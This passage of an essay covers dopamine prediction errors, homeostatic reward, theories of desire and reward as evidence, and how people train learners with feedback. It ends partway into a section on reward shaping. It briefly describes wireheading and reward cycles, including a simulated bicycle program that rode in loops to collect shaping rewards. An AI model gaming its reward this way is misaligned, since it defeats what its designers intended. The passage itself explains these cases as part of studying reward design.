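The neurons responded in much the same way to a piece of apple as to juice, so the signal resembles a single number with no information about the kind of reward. Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal with only this signal to learn from might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. They also suggest that the signal both corrects predictions and directly influences the choice of action. In the simplest version, the animal continues what it is doing while the prediction error is positive and otherwise picks a new action at random. *E. coli* uses a similar rule to move towards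 higher concentrations of sugar, but the animal moves towards places it has learned to value.

A matching pattern does not prove that the bursts cause learning. Leon Kamin's work on rats in the 1960s provided a way to test this. If a light already predicts food and an experimenter adds a sound to the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound, because the food causes no prediction error. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes a 2013 experiment of this kind in which Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons, and the rats did learn about the added cue. Other researchers inhibited the neurons and produced the effect of a negative error. Dopamine therefore works as an update signal, at least in simple tasks like these.

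### Wanting, liking and learning

The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that reward involves three processes that usually occur together but can be separated in experiments. Learning gives the animal its predictions. "Liking" is the pleasure of a taste, which they measure by a rat's reactions. Rats lick their paws and stick out their tongues sideways when they taste sugar, and they gape and shake their heads at nasty tastes. "Wanting", or incentive salience, is the pull of a reward or its cue, which makes a rat approach, sniff and nibble. Berridge and Robinson put both words in quotation marks because neither process has to be conscious.

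According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Dalbir Bindra had already proposed in the 1970s that a cue for reward takes on some of the reward's power to motivate. In the 1980s Frederick Toates added that this power depends on the animal's current state, so the smell of food attracts a hungry animal more than a full one.

The best evidence that liking does not need dopamine comes from rats with nearly all the dopamine in their striatum destroyed. Berridge and Robinson reported in 1998 that these rats would not feed themselves, yet reacted to the taste of sugar as normal rats do. The rats could also still learn to dislike a taste, which is hard to explain if all learning about reward depends on dopamine.

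Other experiments change wanting without teaching the animal anything new. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* uses results in which amphetamine, a drug that raises dopamine, made a cue for sugar more motivating. *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval* (Halbout, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) found that mesolimbic dopamine pathways in rats matter for the reward seeking that a cue triggers, but not for collecting the reward.

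Rats also differ in what attracts them. When a lever slides out of the wall shortly before food drops into a dish, some rats go to the lever and gnaw it, and others go straight to the dish. Both groups have learned that food is coming, so the prediction alone does not determine which object attracts a rat. Dopamine activity also differs between the groups. In *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses*, Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues (2014) therefore doubt that a single model-free prediction error explains this activity.

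### The salt experiment

In these cases the cue had always predicted something good. Robinson (Mike, not Terry) and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used a cue for something disgusting. They trained 12 rats by sliding a metal lever out of the wall with a sound, then running salt solution into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube. The solution was 9% sodium chloride, about three times as salty as seawater, and rats usually won't drink it by choice. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, came before sugar solution, and a third came before nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

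After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of sodium deficiency. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so this state was new to them. The next day the levers came out, but no solution followed. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the other two levers as before. More than 80% of the rats also made liking reactions to the salt lever.

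The rats did not taste the salt again until later that day. It now produced 40 times as many liking reactions as before, but the lever became no more attractive. Five days later, with their sodium restored, the rats partly went back to avoiding the lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the test.

A stored value cannot produce this. If the salt is worth −1 during training, the lever's value ends up near −1. A temporal-difference learner changes that value only when it meets the lever or the salt again, and the rats met neither between training and the test, so they should have avoided the lever at first. Even if salt had followed the lever and was now worth 1, a learner with a learning rate of 0.1 would have needed seven tastings to raise the lever's value above 0. Including sodium deficiency in the state doesn't help, because the lever's value in that state would still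 be at its starting point. If that were 0, the rats would be indifferent to the lever.

The rats must instead have remembered that the lever meant a salty taste, and judged that taste by their present need. Robinson and Berridge describe the result with an equation in which a bodily factor κ modifies the learned value:

Ṽ(s) = (r + log κ) + γV(s′)

Here r is the learned reward, V(s′) is the value of what comes next, and Ṽ is the cue's present pull. In the state in which the rat was trained, κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the cue's pull equals its learned value. If κ rises to 10, a cue with a learned value of −1 and a V(s′) of 0 has a pull of about 1.3. If κ acted on every cue, the third lever would also have become attractive, but the rats ignored it. So κ must apply only to cues for salt, and the equation does not explain how the brain picks them out.

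The experimenters also examined the brains of 21 other rats for Fos, a protein that neurons make after they have been active. The lever and the deficiency together raised Fos by up to 1,700% in the nucleus accumbens, while the deficiency alone raised it much less. The largest rise was in an area where opioids can intensify liking. This connects the change in behaviour to the dopamine system's main targets, though Fos does not measure dopamine release.

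### Reward as the repair of a bodily need

The κ equation takes the effect of the rat's need as given. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive it from the state of the body. They treat the body as a point H whose coordinates are quantities such as temperature, blood sugar and sodium. Each has a set point h\*, its ideal level. Drive is the distance from the set points, and reward is the amount by which an outcome K reduces that distance:

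D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ\* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

The exponents n and m control how quickly drive grows with distance. With a single quantity and both exponents equal to 1, drive is just the gap. Suppose that the set point for sodium is 100 and a drink adds 15:

Sodium at 80: r = |100 − 80| − |100 − 95| = 20 − 5 = 15

Sodium at 100: r = |100 − 100| − |100 − 115| = 0 − 15 = −15

The same drink rewards a deficient rat and punishes a healthy one, so the reward value of a taste can depend on the animal's bodily state. This is one answer to Juechems and Summerfield's question of how an animal assigns reward values to tastes.

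Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal that maximises this reward keeps its body as close as possible to the set points over time. Each reward is the drop in drive over one step. If D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step, the discounted sum of rewards equals D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + …). Since D₀ is fixed, the policy with the highest return has the lowest discounted drive. The proof needs γ to be below 1. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so a rat that nearly died and then recovered would earn the same total reward as one that stayed healthy throughout.

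Dopamine neurons respond to food immediately, so reward must be computed before digestion. Keramati and Gutkin therefore propose that animals use taste to estimate K, the food's effect on the body's internal state. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals could peck a key for water. Animals that received the water in their mouths learned to peck, but those that received it through a tube into the stomach did not, although both routes satisfy thirst equally well. The estimate can be wrong, as with saccharin, which is rewarding because it tastes like food but does not reduce any bodily deficit.

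How much of the salt result the theory explains depends on what the animal stores. If the rat stores only the rewards it has received, the lever keeps its value of −15 and the theory fails, like other accounts that rely on stored values. Keramati and Gutkin also describe a model-based version, in which the animal learns which taste will follow and works out the reward from its current state. This version gives the salt lever a value of 15 the first time the deficient rat sees it, though they did not simulate that test. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, applied the theory to salt-deprived rats and reproduced both their choice of drinks and their dopamine responses, but their simulated rats learned by tasting. Recordings in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for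 sodium* support the basic idea that reward depends on need. Before sodium depletion, salt lowered the firing of rats' dopamine neurons below its normal rate. Afterward, it raised firing more than sugar had.

This kind of planning may predict behavior that rats do not show. In some earlier experiments, rats newly short of salt did not work harder at actions that had once produced it until they had tasted it again. A planner that knew what each action led to should have worked harder at once. Robinson and Berridge think the lever mattered because it was a distinct object that could itself become attractive. With the exponents Keramati and Gutkin prefer, their theory also implies that a strong need makes other rewards less rewarding, but Robinson and Berridge's rats did not measurably lose interest in the sugar lever.

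*Reward Bases*, a 2024 model, stores a separate value for each kind of reward and weights these values by current need. A rat could then have a strong stored value for salt that is weighted negatively one day and positively the next. Direct evidence from neurons is limited so far to recordings from 19 neurons in one monkey, with juice and banana as the rewards.

On the other hand, a factor like κ does not easily explain how animals respond to needs that have not yet arisen. When a cue regularly precedes an injection of alcohol, which cools the body, rats learn to warm themselves when the cue appears. After eight days the injections barely lowered their temperature, and when the cue came without alcohol, their temperature rose above normal. The rat's temperature is still normal when the cue appears, so κ has no deviation to respond to, whereas in the homeostatic theory, preventing the drop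 is rewarding. But that theory has no set point for novelty or company, so it does not explain why Harlow's monkeys worked on their puzzles.

### Rats with electrodes

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would return to a place where they had received electric current through an electrode in the brain, and would press a lever to get more. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* describes their work as early evidence linking dopamine neurons to reward, and Schultz and colleagues note that pathways associated with these neurons are among the best places to put the electrode. Rats often choose the current over food and sex. Stimulating the reward signal directly, instead of bringing about what it normally signals, is now called *wireheading*.

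Prediction errors may explain why the current could compete so well. The value of a lever that delivers food stops rising when it matches the value of the food. But suppose the current produces an error of 1 however well the rat predicts it. At a learning rate of 0.1, the value of the lever that delivers it rises by 0.1 with every press. After 50 presses it has risen by 5, while the value of a lever for food worth 1 never exceeds 1. Some researchers explain drug addiction in a similar way, though Dudhabhate and Costa report extensive debate about whether this is right.

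The electrode breaks Sutton and Barto's condition that an agent must not be able to change its reward at will. The rat presses because earlier presses were followed by the current, just as it would press for food, and it need not know that it has a reward signal. The pressing does not show that the current is pleasant, since wanting can increase without liking. Before electrodes existed, the reward signal was a good guide to food and mates, and there was no selection pressure to protect it from direct stimulation.

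### Whether dopamine tracks predictions or causes

All the explanations so far assume that an animal learns by predicting forwards, from the cue to the reward. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed that it learns backwards, from the reward to the cue. In their model, called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), a reward prompts the brain to look for what came before it, and dopamine signals that an event is worth tracing to its causes. Suppose that a bell rings 100 times and food comes ten times, always after a bell. An animal predicting forwards would learn that food follows a bell 10% of the time, while an animal looking backwards would learn that a bell came before every meal.

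In ANCCR, the memory that links an earlier event to a reward fades more slowly when rewards are further apart (*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, 2026), so each reward should teach more when rewards are widely spaced. Burke, Taylor and colleagues, a group that includes Jeong, tested this in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) with thirsty mice that heard a short tone before each drop of sugar water. Mice that waited 60 seconds between trials needed 94 trials on average before they licked in anticipation, while mice that waited 600 seconds needed 8.8. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 and 3.6 trials, respectively. Both groups took about the same total training time to learn, although the second had about a tenth as many pairings of tone and reward. The same held for intervals of 30 and 300 seconds, and a threefold difference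 in the spacing of electric shocks had a threefold effect on learning from them.

Standard temporal-difference learning does not predict this, because its learning rate is a free parameter that does not depend on the experimenter's schedule. A modeller could make the rate proportional to the time between rewards, but the theory gives no reason to do so. Other accounts also treat timing as central. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* that learning depends on how much a cue reveals about when reward will come, and that dopamine release reflects this.

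The main reply came from Qian and colleagues, who gave mice extra rewards after they had learned a cue. If 50 rewards follow the cue and the experimenters add 50 others, the cue comes before only half of all rewards, whether or not the extra ones have a cue of their own. On a simple backwards count, both kinds of extra reward should weaken the cue equally, but rewards without a cue weakened it more. This fits a forward prediction, because unannounced rewards make the mouse expect reward all the time, so the cue adds less. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, published in January 2026, defends ANCCR by arguing that mice may treat the two cues as one kind of thing, so that every reward with a cue still supports the link between cues and reward. This is possible, but it is an extra assumption, much like a learning rate adjusted to fit the spacing of rewards.

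Dopamine also increases gradually as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the simplest prediction-error model does not allow. Modellers can reproduce these ramps by assuming that value rises more steeply near the goal. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) found in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* that the ramps depend on the time between trials, the kind of variable that matters in ANCCR.

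In May 2026 Dudhabhate and Costa described heated debate in the field. They count the resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors among the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they think temporal-difference learning will need major changes or a replacement. Their strongest evidence for this is that dopamine contributes to learning even when no reward is involved. Some dopamine neurons also respond when one reward replaces another of similar value. Both findings could be explained if dopamine signals errors in predicting more than value, such as which event will come next.

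Neither side of the dispute over causes denies that dopamine helps animals learn. A separate question is whether it also drives behaviour when it is released. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (March 2026) used temporal-difference learning to model mice that licked in anticipation of reward while experimenters weakened the link between cue and reward. It concludes that the burst of dopamine at the cue drives the licking as well as the learning.

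## Human goals: three accounts of what plays the part of reward

The thirsty mice in those experiments worked for sugar water, so their reward is easy to identify. The reward is less obvious for a mathematician who has spent ten years on a theorem and also wants her children to flourish. If her brain learns from prediction errors, as the dopamine recordings suggest, something in her must supply the reward term, R, in the equation.

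The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) describes what he calls the puzzle of reward in *Evidentialism about Reward*. A person's reward has to update her, so it should be simple enough for an innate mechanism to deliver, but it also has to be what she is ultimately trying to achieve. The taste of sugar could update a mathematician, but her goal is to find a proof, and she was hardly born with a detector for proofs. The standard theory avoids the puzzle only because it uses one number for both purposes.

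### Innate signals

Nativists hold that reward is the signal that a few kinds of stimulus trigger from birth, above all high-calorie food, sex and injury. Anything else, such as a $20 bill, is a secondary reward. De Font-Reaulx thinks that much of neuroscience assumes this view, and it suits temporal-difference learning, which needs a stable number to learn from. The theorem would then be like the can robot's charging dock, valuable for what it leads to, which in the theorem's case is perhaps a salary and admirers.

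He objects that this makes science and love merely means to food and sex. Philosophers have long made the same complaint about psychological hedonism, the theory that people only pursue their own pleasure. He also raises the problem of wireheading. If the mathematician wants the signal itself, her best life would be spent pressing a button that produces it. But people treat even mild versions, such as compulsive scrolling on a phone, as a problem, and can resist them on reflection.

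A longer list of innate rewards weakens the complaint about science and love. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, cites evidence that very young children in every culture studied seek bonds with adults and help other people. Curiosity also belongs on the list if it is a primary reward. So the mathematician's care for her children and some of her pleasure in puzzles may be innate, although no list of innate rewards could include this particular theorem.

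Adding to the list does not solve the problem of wireheading, because the button sets off the signal regardless of what normally does. A nativist can reply that the mathematician does not pursue the signal. The policy-gradient robot learned from reward without representing it, and innate signals might have trained her to care about theorems in the same way. This is plausible, but it explains how she acquired her goals without identifying what in her present state of mind makes a proof worth ten years of work.

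### How new things become rewarding

Learning might also lead people and animals to value new things for themselves. Rigoli calls such things ends, as opposed to means. Experimenters have tested this in rats by turning on a light each time before giving them food. Afterwards the rats will press a lever that produces only the light. They might do so because they still expect food, so in 2005 Parkinson and colleagues first gave the food together with a drug that causes sickness, much as Adams and Dickinson had done. The rats still pressed for the light, and Rigoli concludes that it had become an end.

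A less exciting explanation of the result is that the light kept the value a model-free learner had stored for it while the food was good. Rigoli agrees that the light got its value in this way, but argues that the stored value then enters the reward function the rat uses for planning. The two accounts should make different predictions over time, because only something valued for itself should go on attracting the rat without food. In experiments, the light gradually loses its effect, as secondary rewards do. Rigoli replies that the light may keep its value even when it no longer affects behaviour, since salivation and similar responses often return in a new place after they have died out. Nobody has yet checked whether the same is true of things that animals work for.

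Goals like the mathematician's are even less like a light in a cage. In a proposal he calls speculative, Rigoli suggests that someone whose family approves when she attends services, wears traditional clothes and obeys her parents may infer that she values tradition, and then pursue it in new situations.

People may also acquire goals by watching others. In 2008, Greer and Singer-Dudek gave children aged three to five a plastic disc for each correct answer, and the discs did not improve their performance. The children then watched other children receive discs while working on a task, but could not see what those children did to get them. After this, discs did improve the first group's performance. The discs had never come with anything else the children wanted, so Rigoli considers this the best evidence that people can adopt another person's goal as their own. A nativist could answer that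 having what other children have is rewarding from birth. Settling this would require testing whether the children still worked for discs when alone.

In his talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Chandra Sripada gives nativism a more flexible form. His example is a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. The fan's innate rewards include camaraderie with his father and friends and the sight of athletic skill. Through a process Sripada calls attachment, the team itself becomes a source of reward signals. On this view, people inherit a basis for forming attachments, and their surroundings determine what they become attached to.

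This answers the complaint that nativism turns everything into a means. The fan wants the Lions to win, and would presumably still want it if he watched alone. Likewise, the mathematician could have come to number theory through a kind teacher and now care about the theorem itself. But Sripada only sketches the process. He suggests that learners infer a hidden cause behind several rewarding experiences. That does not yet explain why the boy becomes attached to the team rather than the sofa, which was also there for every game.

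### Progress towards a goal

In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield (2019) start from goals instead. They extend the homeostatic theory of reward beyond the body, so that a person has set points for things like financial stability and moral worth as well as for water and warmth. Reward is still the drop in distance to the set points, which here means progress towards the person's goals.

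Suppose the proof needs eight lemmas and the mathematician has three, so her distance from the goal is 5. Proving a fourth lemma gives a reward of 1. If she then finds a mistake in it, the reward is −1.

With several goals, the distances combine. Say she is 4 units from the proof and 3 from the family life she wants. The combined straight-line distance is √(4² + 3²) = 5. One unit of progress on the proof reduces this to 4.24, a reward of 0.76, while one unit at home reduces it to 4.47, a reward of 0.53. Progress on the more distant goal earns a larger reward, but the difference shrinks as she gets closer to that goal.

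Juechems and Summerfield argue that this is also a more realistic picture of how people plan. A school student choosing a career cannot compare the return from every possible future. Once she settles on becoming a lawyer, she can judge law school, exams and tonight's party by whether they move her closer to that goal or further from it. They cite a study in which taxi drivers tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even when customers were plentiful.

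They also describe an experiment in which people ran a virtual zoo. On each turn, participants chose between offers of lions and elephants, and their pay depended on whichever animal they had fewer of, so 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units. Activity in a region of the prefrontal cortex tracked how much each choice evened up the numbers. This fits the idea that the brain computes distance to a goal, but because of the payment rule, someone who cared only about money would also have aimed for an even zoo.

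The goal-based view describes the mathematician better than nativism does. She wants the proof, and a button that gave her pleasure would not help her find it. But the view must also explain how the proof became a set point. If she learned to have this goal, something must have guided the learning, and on this view goals are what guide learning. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge this circularity. They suggest that basic needs may lead to simple goals, which then require more complex ones, and that other goals may come from friends and advertisers, but they admit that they do not know how people arrive at their goals.

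De Font-Reaulx adds that a goal such as proving the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, plays a very different role in the mind from calories. The lemma count above leaves out one part of the difference. People taste food at once and can learn from the taste immediately, but nobody knows in advance how many lemmas a proof will take, and a mathematician may work for years without being able to tell whether she is closer to finishing it.

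### Choosing goals that bring good surprises

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a rule by which an agent could choose its own goals. The agent may adopt any state as its goal, and then gets a reward of 1 on reaching that state and 0 otherwise. It adopts the goal with the highest *expected prediction error*, which is the discounted sum of the prediction errors it will meet along the way. Most of this sum cancels out, because the estimate that each step adds for the next state is subtracted again one step later. What remains is

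U = V − V̂

V is the return the agent would actually get by pursuing the goal, and V̂ is the return it currently expects. For a jigsaw the mathematician has done many times, both might be 0.9, and for a problem far beyond her, both are 0, so U is 0 in each case. If a lemma has a true value of 0.6 and she estimates it at 0.2, U is 0.4, so she works on the lemma. Once she can prove it easily, her estimate matches the true value and she moves on.

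Gershman's best evidence comes from children's play. Chu and Schulz put some pencils on a wall within easy reach and others high enough that children had to jump for them. Most four- and five-year-olds took an easy one when told to get a pencil, but preferred to jump when the experimenters suggested making a game of it. In another task, all the children walked straight to a box of stickers when told to fetch them, but most followed a spiral on the floor when told to play. Adults set themselves arbitrary goals too, and Gershman gives the example of Bruce Masters, who holds a record for visiting 46,495 pubs.

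One difficulty with the formula is that the agent does not know V, and if it could foresee that a goal would turn out better than expected, it should raise its expectation at once. Gershman holds the estimate fixed while the agent chooses, and says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm. The formula also poorly explains the mathematician's interest in her children, which does not fade when they flourish just as she expected. A fuller version, V − (1 − α)V̂, allows for this by keeping a fraction α of the ordinary value. With α at 0.3 and both V and V̂ at 0.9, a pull of 0.27 remains.

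Some circularity also remains, because the agent did not choose its preference for good surprises. Sripada argues that this is unavoidable, because an agent that learns its reward function needs a higher-order reward function to learn it by, and that one has to come from outside the learning. If he is right, Gershman's agent fits the nativist account, with a single innate reward. That is still progress, since temporal-difference learning already computes prediction errors, and no one has to explain how evolution produced an innate reward for proving theorems.

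### What it is to want something

Most philosophers would say that wanting the proof means being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Warren Quinn's counterexample is a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. It would be odd to say that he wants the radios on.

Timothy Schroeder defined desire differently, in terms of how the brain learns. *Desire* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarises his view as holding that an organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) discusses the version that Schroeder later developed with Nomy Arpaly, in which to want something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward. Their example is Juan, a beginner who steps back at the right moment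 while dancing and sees his partner smile. If Juan's brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, he wants the smile, or more likely the approval behind it. Such desires are lasting features of how a brain is organised, so the mathematician can want her proof while she is asleep.

If this is correct, the two demands in de Font-Reaulx's puzzle are the same, because for something to be wanted is for it to be able to drive learning. The reward is also something in the world, such as the approval or the proof, rather than the dopamine, so the theory gives no reason to press a button that releases dopamine. Strangely, though, it implies that a creature that could neither move nor feel would have desires as long as it could represent things and learn from them in the right way. The policy-gradient robot comes close to wanting cans on this definition, since its can counter drives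 its learning, though it would keep collecting them after everyone had told it that cans were worthless.

In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of Schroeder's 2004 book *Three Faces of Desire* doubts that reward in the ordinary sense is the same as what reinforces behaviour. In ordinary speech, a reward is something a person deserves or has consciously worked for. If the two differ, a theory of reinforcement need not explain what people want.

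Pober accepts most of the theory but thinks it identifies desire with the wrong part of the learning system. In Pober's example, Marge has never eaten frog legs and finds the thought disgusting, but she tries them to be polite and loves them. The original theory seems to imply that she wanted frog legs all along, because her brain was already set to treat the taste as a reward. Pober instead identifies desire with expected reward, so Marge starts wanting frog legs when she comes to expect something good from them. In reinforcement learning terms, this moves desire from the reward function to the value function. The mathematician then wants the proof because she predicts that it will be rewarding, which again raises the question of what she is predicting.

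### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx's own answer, *evidentialism*, is that a person estimates a quantity he calls *basic value*, and the reward signal is only evidence she uses to update that estimate. He compares this to seeing. When she looks at a tree, the light on her retina changes her estimate of how far away it is, but she is estimating the distance, not the light. In the same way, the taste of a doughnut raises her estimate of how valuable doughnuts are.

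This removes the circularity, because basic value stays the same throughout her life and only her estimates of it change. Her estimates can also change without any reward signal. If she reads that the doughnut has 600 calories, she wants it less before tasting it again. She could come to value the theorem partly through the pleasure of working on it and partly through reasoning about why it matters. Pressing a button for reward would be pointless, since she would know that the evidence it produced was misleading.

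A 2024 essay, *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, develops the same idea with escamoles, a Mexican dish of ant larvae. Someone enjoys the dish, learns what it is and feels disgust. Suppose she started out 50% sure that escamoles are bad by her own standards, and disgust is nine times as likely with bad foods as with good ones. The disgust should then make her 90% sure that they are bad. But if she knows that almost anything made of insects disgusts her, whether good or bad, she should stay near 50%. This effect, which statisticians call explaining away, is a testable consequence of treating reward as evidence.

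The hard part is saying what basic value is. In his dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, de Font-Reaulx holds that rational people no more determine the value of an option than they determine its weight. He denies that this commits him to real values in the world. He imagines Kurt, who pursues holiness and whose estimates of holiness explain everything he does, even if nothing is holy. This explains behaviour, but it weakens the account of wireheading. Kurt can consider a drug-induced feeling of holiness misleading by his own standards, but nobody can say he is right unless something in the world makes his estimates accurate.

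The signals might represent adaptive value, roughly what helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. In The Brains Blog's *Pleasure and Desire*, Peter Carruthers argues that pleasure carries information about this value. This would give the estimates a standard of accuracy, though perhaps not one the mathematician would accept, since she may know that the theorem will do nothing for her descendants and think it no less worth proving. De Font-Reaulx also distinguishes reward signals from pleasure, so the two accounts cannot simply be combined.

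### Telling the accounts apart

Some of the most appealing examples, including the doughnut, don't distinguish between the accounts. A nativist account in which the planner represents the effects of calories on the body also predicts that a person will want the doughnut less after reading the label.

A better test would be to give volunteers a pleasant drug along with an unfamiliar food, then tell half of them about the drug. If people were simple temporal-difference learners, both groups would like the food equally, while an evidentialist would expect the informed group to like it less. But a nativist could explain that difference too, because a planner could credit the pleasure to the drug. A more informative measure is whether the informed volunteers would then want the drug for its own sake. They should if the reward signal is their target, but they have no reason to if it is only evidence.

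Drug use outside the laboratory poses a difficulty for evidentialists. Gershman cites studies of people who plan carefully and skilfully to get heroin or prescription drugs, and these people are well aware that the drug causes the feeling. De Font-Reaulx could answer that illusions still look real after we understand them. But if so, knowing the source of the feeling corrects people's beliefs about value more reliably than their behaviour, and his claim that a rational agent would not wirehead describes an ideal more than it describes people.

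Experiments with rats also bear on whether animals have to learn what a reward is worth. In a 1992 experiment, Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then fed some of them until they were full. When the lever gave no food, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When it gave food again, the full rats ate it and soon stopped pressing. They apparently had to learn by tasting that food is worth less on a full stomach, as one would expect if taste is evidence. The salt-deprived rats, however, approached the salt lever before they had tasted anything. To explain this, an evidentialist would have to count the bodily need itself as evidence, which would make the view hard to distinguish from one that posits a planner with homeostatic reward.

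Accounts of goals acquired in a lifetime can be compared by how long those goals last without whatever first supported them. A learned value that depends on innate reward should decline when the reward stops, while an attachment or a set point should not. Rigoli cites long-term studies in which people mostly form their ethical values by the end of adolescence and keep them, which favours attachments or set points. But those people usually stay among others who approve of the same values, so the support may never have stopped.

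Progress and surprise are easier to separate. Researchers could give people two tasks that bring equal progress towards a goal, one going as they expect and the other going better. On Juechems and Summerfield's account the rewards are equal, but Gershman's rule favours the task people underestimated. Both accounts can explain the existing finding that people choose tasks at which they are improving. Gershman also proposes stimulating dopamine neurons in animals to see whether this changes which goals they choose, and not just how hard they work for the goals they have.

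## How people train others with reward and punishment

Some children in Greer and Singer-Dudek's experiment came to want plastic discs just by watching others receive them. Adults more often influence children on purpose, by praising, scolding, grading or handing out treats. Psychologists call this evaluative feedback, and many have assumed that it affects people's behavior the way food affects a rat's.

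Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Social is special* that research has had limited success when it assumes that learners treat rewards and punishments from others like any other outcome. In the 1950s and 1960s, psychologists tried to explain children's socialisation by conditioning, with some success, but the field moved on to other theories. Biologists expected animals to reward and punish one another often but found surprisingly few cases. Computer scientists let people train reward-maximising programs by hand, and the programs often forgot earlier lessons or picked up habits that their trainers failed to notice.

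*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested one explanation, that people do not give feedback in the form a reward-maximiser needs. It gives the example of Alex, a two-year-old whose parents give him candy for using the toilet. Alex could conclude that the toilet is a good way to get candy, or that using the toilet must be right because his parents rewarded it.

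### Feedback as reward and feedback as evidence

The first Alex is a reward-maximiser. He values action a in situation s at

Q(s, a) = f + max E[γfₜ₊₁ + γ²fₜ₊₂ + …]

Here f is the feedback for the action itself, the bracket contains the discounted future feedback, and "max" means he chooses the best policy from then on. He takes the action with the highest Q. He works like the can robot, except that his feedback comes from his parents instead of a can counter.

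The second Alex treats feedback as evidence about π\*, the policy his parents want him to learn:

P(π\* | h) ∝ P(π\*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π\*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π\*) × …

The learner starts with a prior probability for each policy π\* the trainer might have in mind. For every piece of feedback in the history h, the learner multiplies that probability by how likely the feedback would be if π\* were the right policy. The learner then takes the action most likely to be correct.

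Ho and colleagues represent feedback as a number f from −1 to 1 and set its likelihood at 1/(1 + e^(−2f)) for a correct action and 1/(1 + e^(2f)) for a wrong one. Suppose a dog can go left or right and has no idea which is correct. After a treat worth 1 for going left, it is 88% sure that left is correct. A second treat makes it 98% sure, and more treats change almost nothing. If the owner does nothing, f is 0, both likelihoods are 0.5, and the dog's beliefs stay the same.

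Both learners behave alike when the task is a single action, such as pressing a lever once. They can behave differently when a learner can go back and earn the same reward again.

### Positive reward cycles

Ho and colleagues designed a task in which a dog has to cross a three-by-three garden of tiles, from the bottom left corner to a house at the top right. The path goes up the left side and along the top, so the correct route is up, up, right, right. The other four tiles are flowerbeds.

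Suppose the owner gives 1 for each correct step and nothing otherwise, and the discount rate is 0.9. Walking straight home earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44, and then the session ends. Stepping forward and back forever earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, as with the can robot, for a discounted total of 5.26. A reward-maximising dog will therefore never enter the house. A *positive reward cycle* is a loop like this, which returns the learner to its starting point and gives more reward than the intended behaviour.

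Punishing wrong steps may not be enough to prevent a loop. The table gives the return from the starting tile for three routes under four ways of giving feedback. The six-step loop goes up twice and right once along the path, then down through two flowerbeds and left to the start.

| Owner's feedback | Straight home | Forward and back for ever | Six-step loop for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for correct steps, 0 for others | 3.44 | 5.26 | 7.04 |
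| 1 for correct steps, −1 for others | 3.44 | 0.53 | 4.09 |
| 1 for any step onto the path or into the house, −1 for steps into flowerbeds | 3.44 | 10 | 4.09 |
| 1 for entering the house, 0 for others | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |

An owner who punishes every wrong step stops the dog from pacing back and forth, but looping through the flowerbeds still earns more reward than going home, because leaving the flowerbeds counts as a correct step. Rewarding only arrival removes all these cycles, and larger punishments would work too. So would a dog that gives less weight to future rewards, since at a discount rate of 0.5 going home earns 1.88 and pacing only 1.33. Some programs that learn from human trainers therefore give immediate rewards more weight, but then they cannot usefully apply what they learn to later actions.

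An owner who rewards a dog only for reaching the house gives it no help until it happens to get there. Engineers face the same problem when they reward a program only for reaching a goal. They can add shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for progress along the way, but carelessly chosen ones can lead the program to repeat a cycle of actions. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm gave a program extra rewards while it learned to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, and it rode in a loop, collecting them repeatedly.

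Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds to each move from s to s′ the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

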